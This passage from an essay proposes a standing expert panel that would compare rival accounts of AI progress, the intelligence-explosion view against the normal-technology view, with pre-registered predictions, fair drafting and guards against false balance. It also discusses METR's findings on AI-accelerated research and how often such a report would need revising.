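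People have already interpreted the doubling according to their own accounts of AI. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and adds that superintelligence could follow within a year if the speed-up compounds. A supporter of the normal-technology account could accept the doubling and reply that hospitals and courts have not yet changed how they use AI.

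Toner and colleagues expected this. They found that each side has assumptions that let it explain away contrary results. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a limit on its intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames the software that connects the model to the computer. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the dispute. This is the best reason to make each side write down what would count against its view before the data arrive, much as a Cochrane protocol records a reviewer's methods in advance. Each side could, for example, state the pace it expects METR to find at Anthropic in October 2027.

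*When AI Builds AI* comes closest to the format. It names the models, lists indicators to collect, such as the gap between a company's internal and public models, and reports broad agreement that governments should prepare now for extreme scenarios. It doesn't attach dates to the models or say how many participants favoured each. The Asterisk article has dates and shared policies but covers only its authors' two accounts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, divides each position into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, which would help a panel fill in the row of claims.

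The panel would also need a procedure for writing fair entries. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that a reply to them by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, mostly talked past them and identified different cruxes from their own. The joint article went better. The researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted it after talking with both sides, who then rewrote it until they were satisfied. A panel could have a neutral drafter do the same for each account, then invite critics to add a list of what they dispute. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* already contains such a list. It rejects six theses, including the claim that control without alignment is enough.

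### Objections to the format

Someone has to decide which accounts to include, and a report with only two columns would leave some people out. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that arguing about an explosion is the wrong way to discuss AI safety. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, rejects the normal-technology label on other grounds. Instead of a fixed list, the panel could publish a rule that admits any account whose supporters can fill in every row. It would also name the accounts it turned away and give its reasons.

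Even that rule favours some accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor think that scenarios for particular years make sense only within the rival worldview. They do offer undated tests, such as their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The panel should accept undated tests that are this specific. Someone who rejects the rows themselves would still need the right to publish a signed dissent.

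False balance is a more serious danger, because two columns of equal width look like an even split, as the paired comments did in Koehler's experiment. The panel should therefore print, beside each account's name, the share of experts who hold it, based on a survey with a known sample. It should also print how past forecasts turned out, since a majority can be wrong. As Williams notes, superforecasters in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

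Interested parties could exploit the format by submitting several versions of the same account. A company might fund three versions of the case for light regulation, so that its critics' view appears to be only one of four. Seismologists group near-identical equations, and the panel could likewise merge accounts that make the same predictions. "Explosion" and "fizzle" would stay separate because they end differently, although they begin in the same way.

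The merging rule would not stop a company from controlling the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A panel that depends on company data should insist on being able to publish at least that much.

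Some users, such as budget offices, need a single number. The panel could give them a formula and let them choose the weight. If *w* is the weight on the concerned group, the linear average of the risk is 0.12% + 19.88% × *w*. The $20 trillion measure costs less than $10 million per death if the risk is above 2.5%, which requires *w* to be above about 0.12. The decision then depends on whether the concerned group deserves more than about an eighth of the weight, which people can debate openly. The weight may not matter for cheaper measures or for policies that both sides support.

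AI also changes faster than panels work, so a report that took two years would describe an outdated debate. Toner and colleagues did not publish their participants' July 2025 views until January 2026. Between April and November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, then judged METR's result to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

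But the parts of the report would go out of date at different speeds. Narayanan defended much the same causal claims in July 2026 as in April 2025, so a panel could revise the accounts once a year and the evidence every few months. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR plans similar regular public assessments of a narrower question, whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. These would draw on real incidents, tests of the most advanced models and information from the companies. As such results appear, a small permanent staff could record them under each account's predictions, and the panel would need to meet only to decide whether an account had failed its own test.
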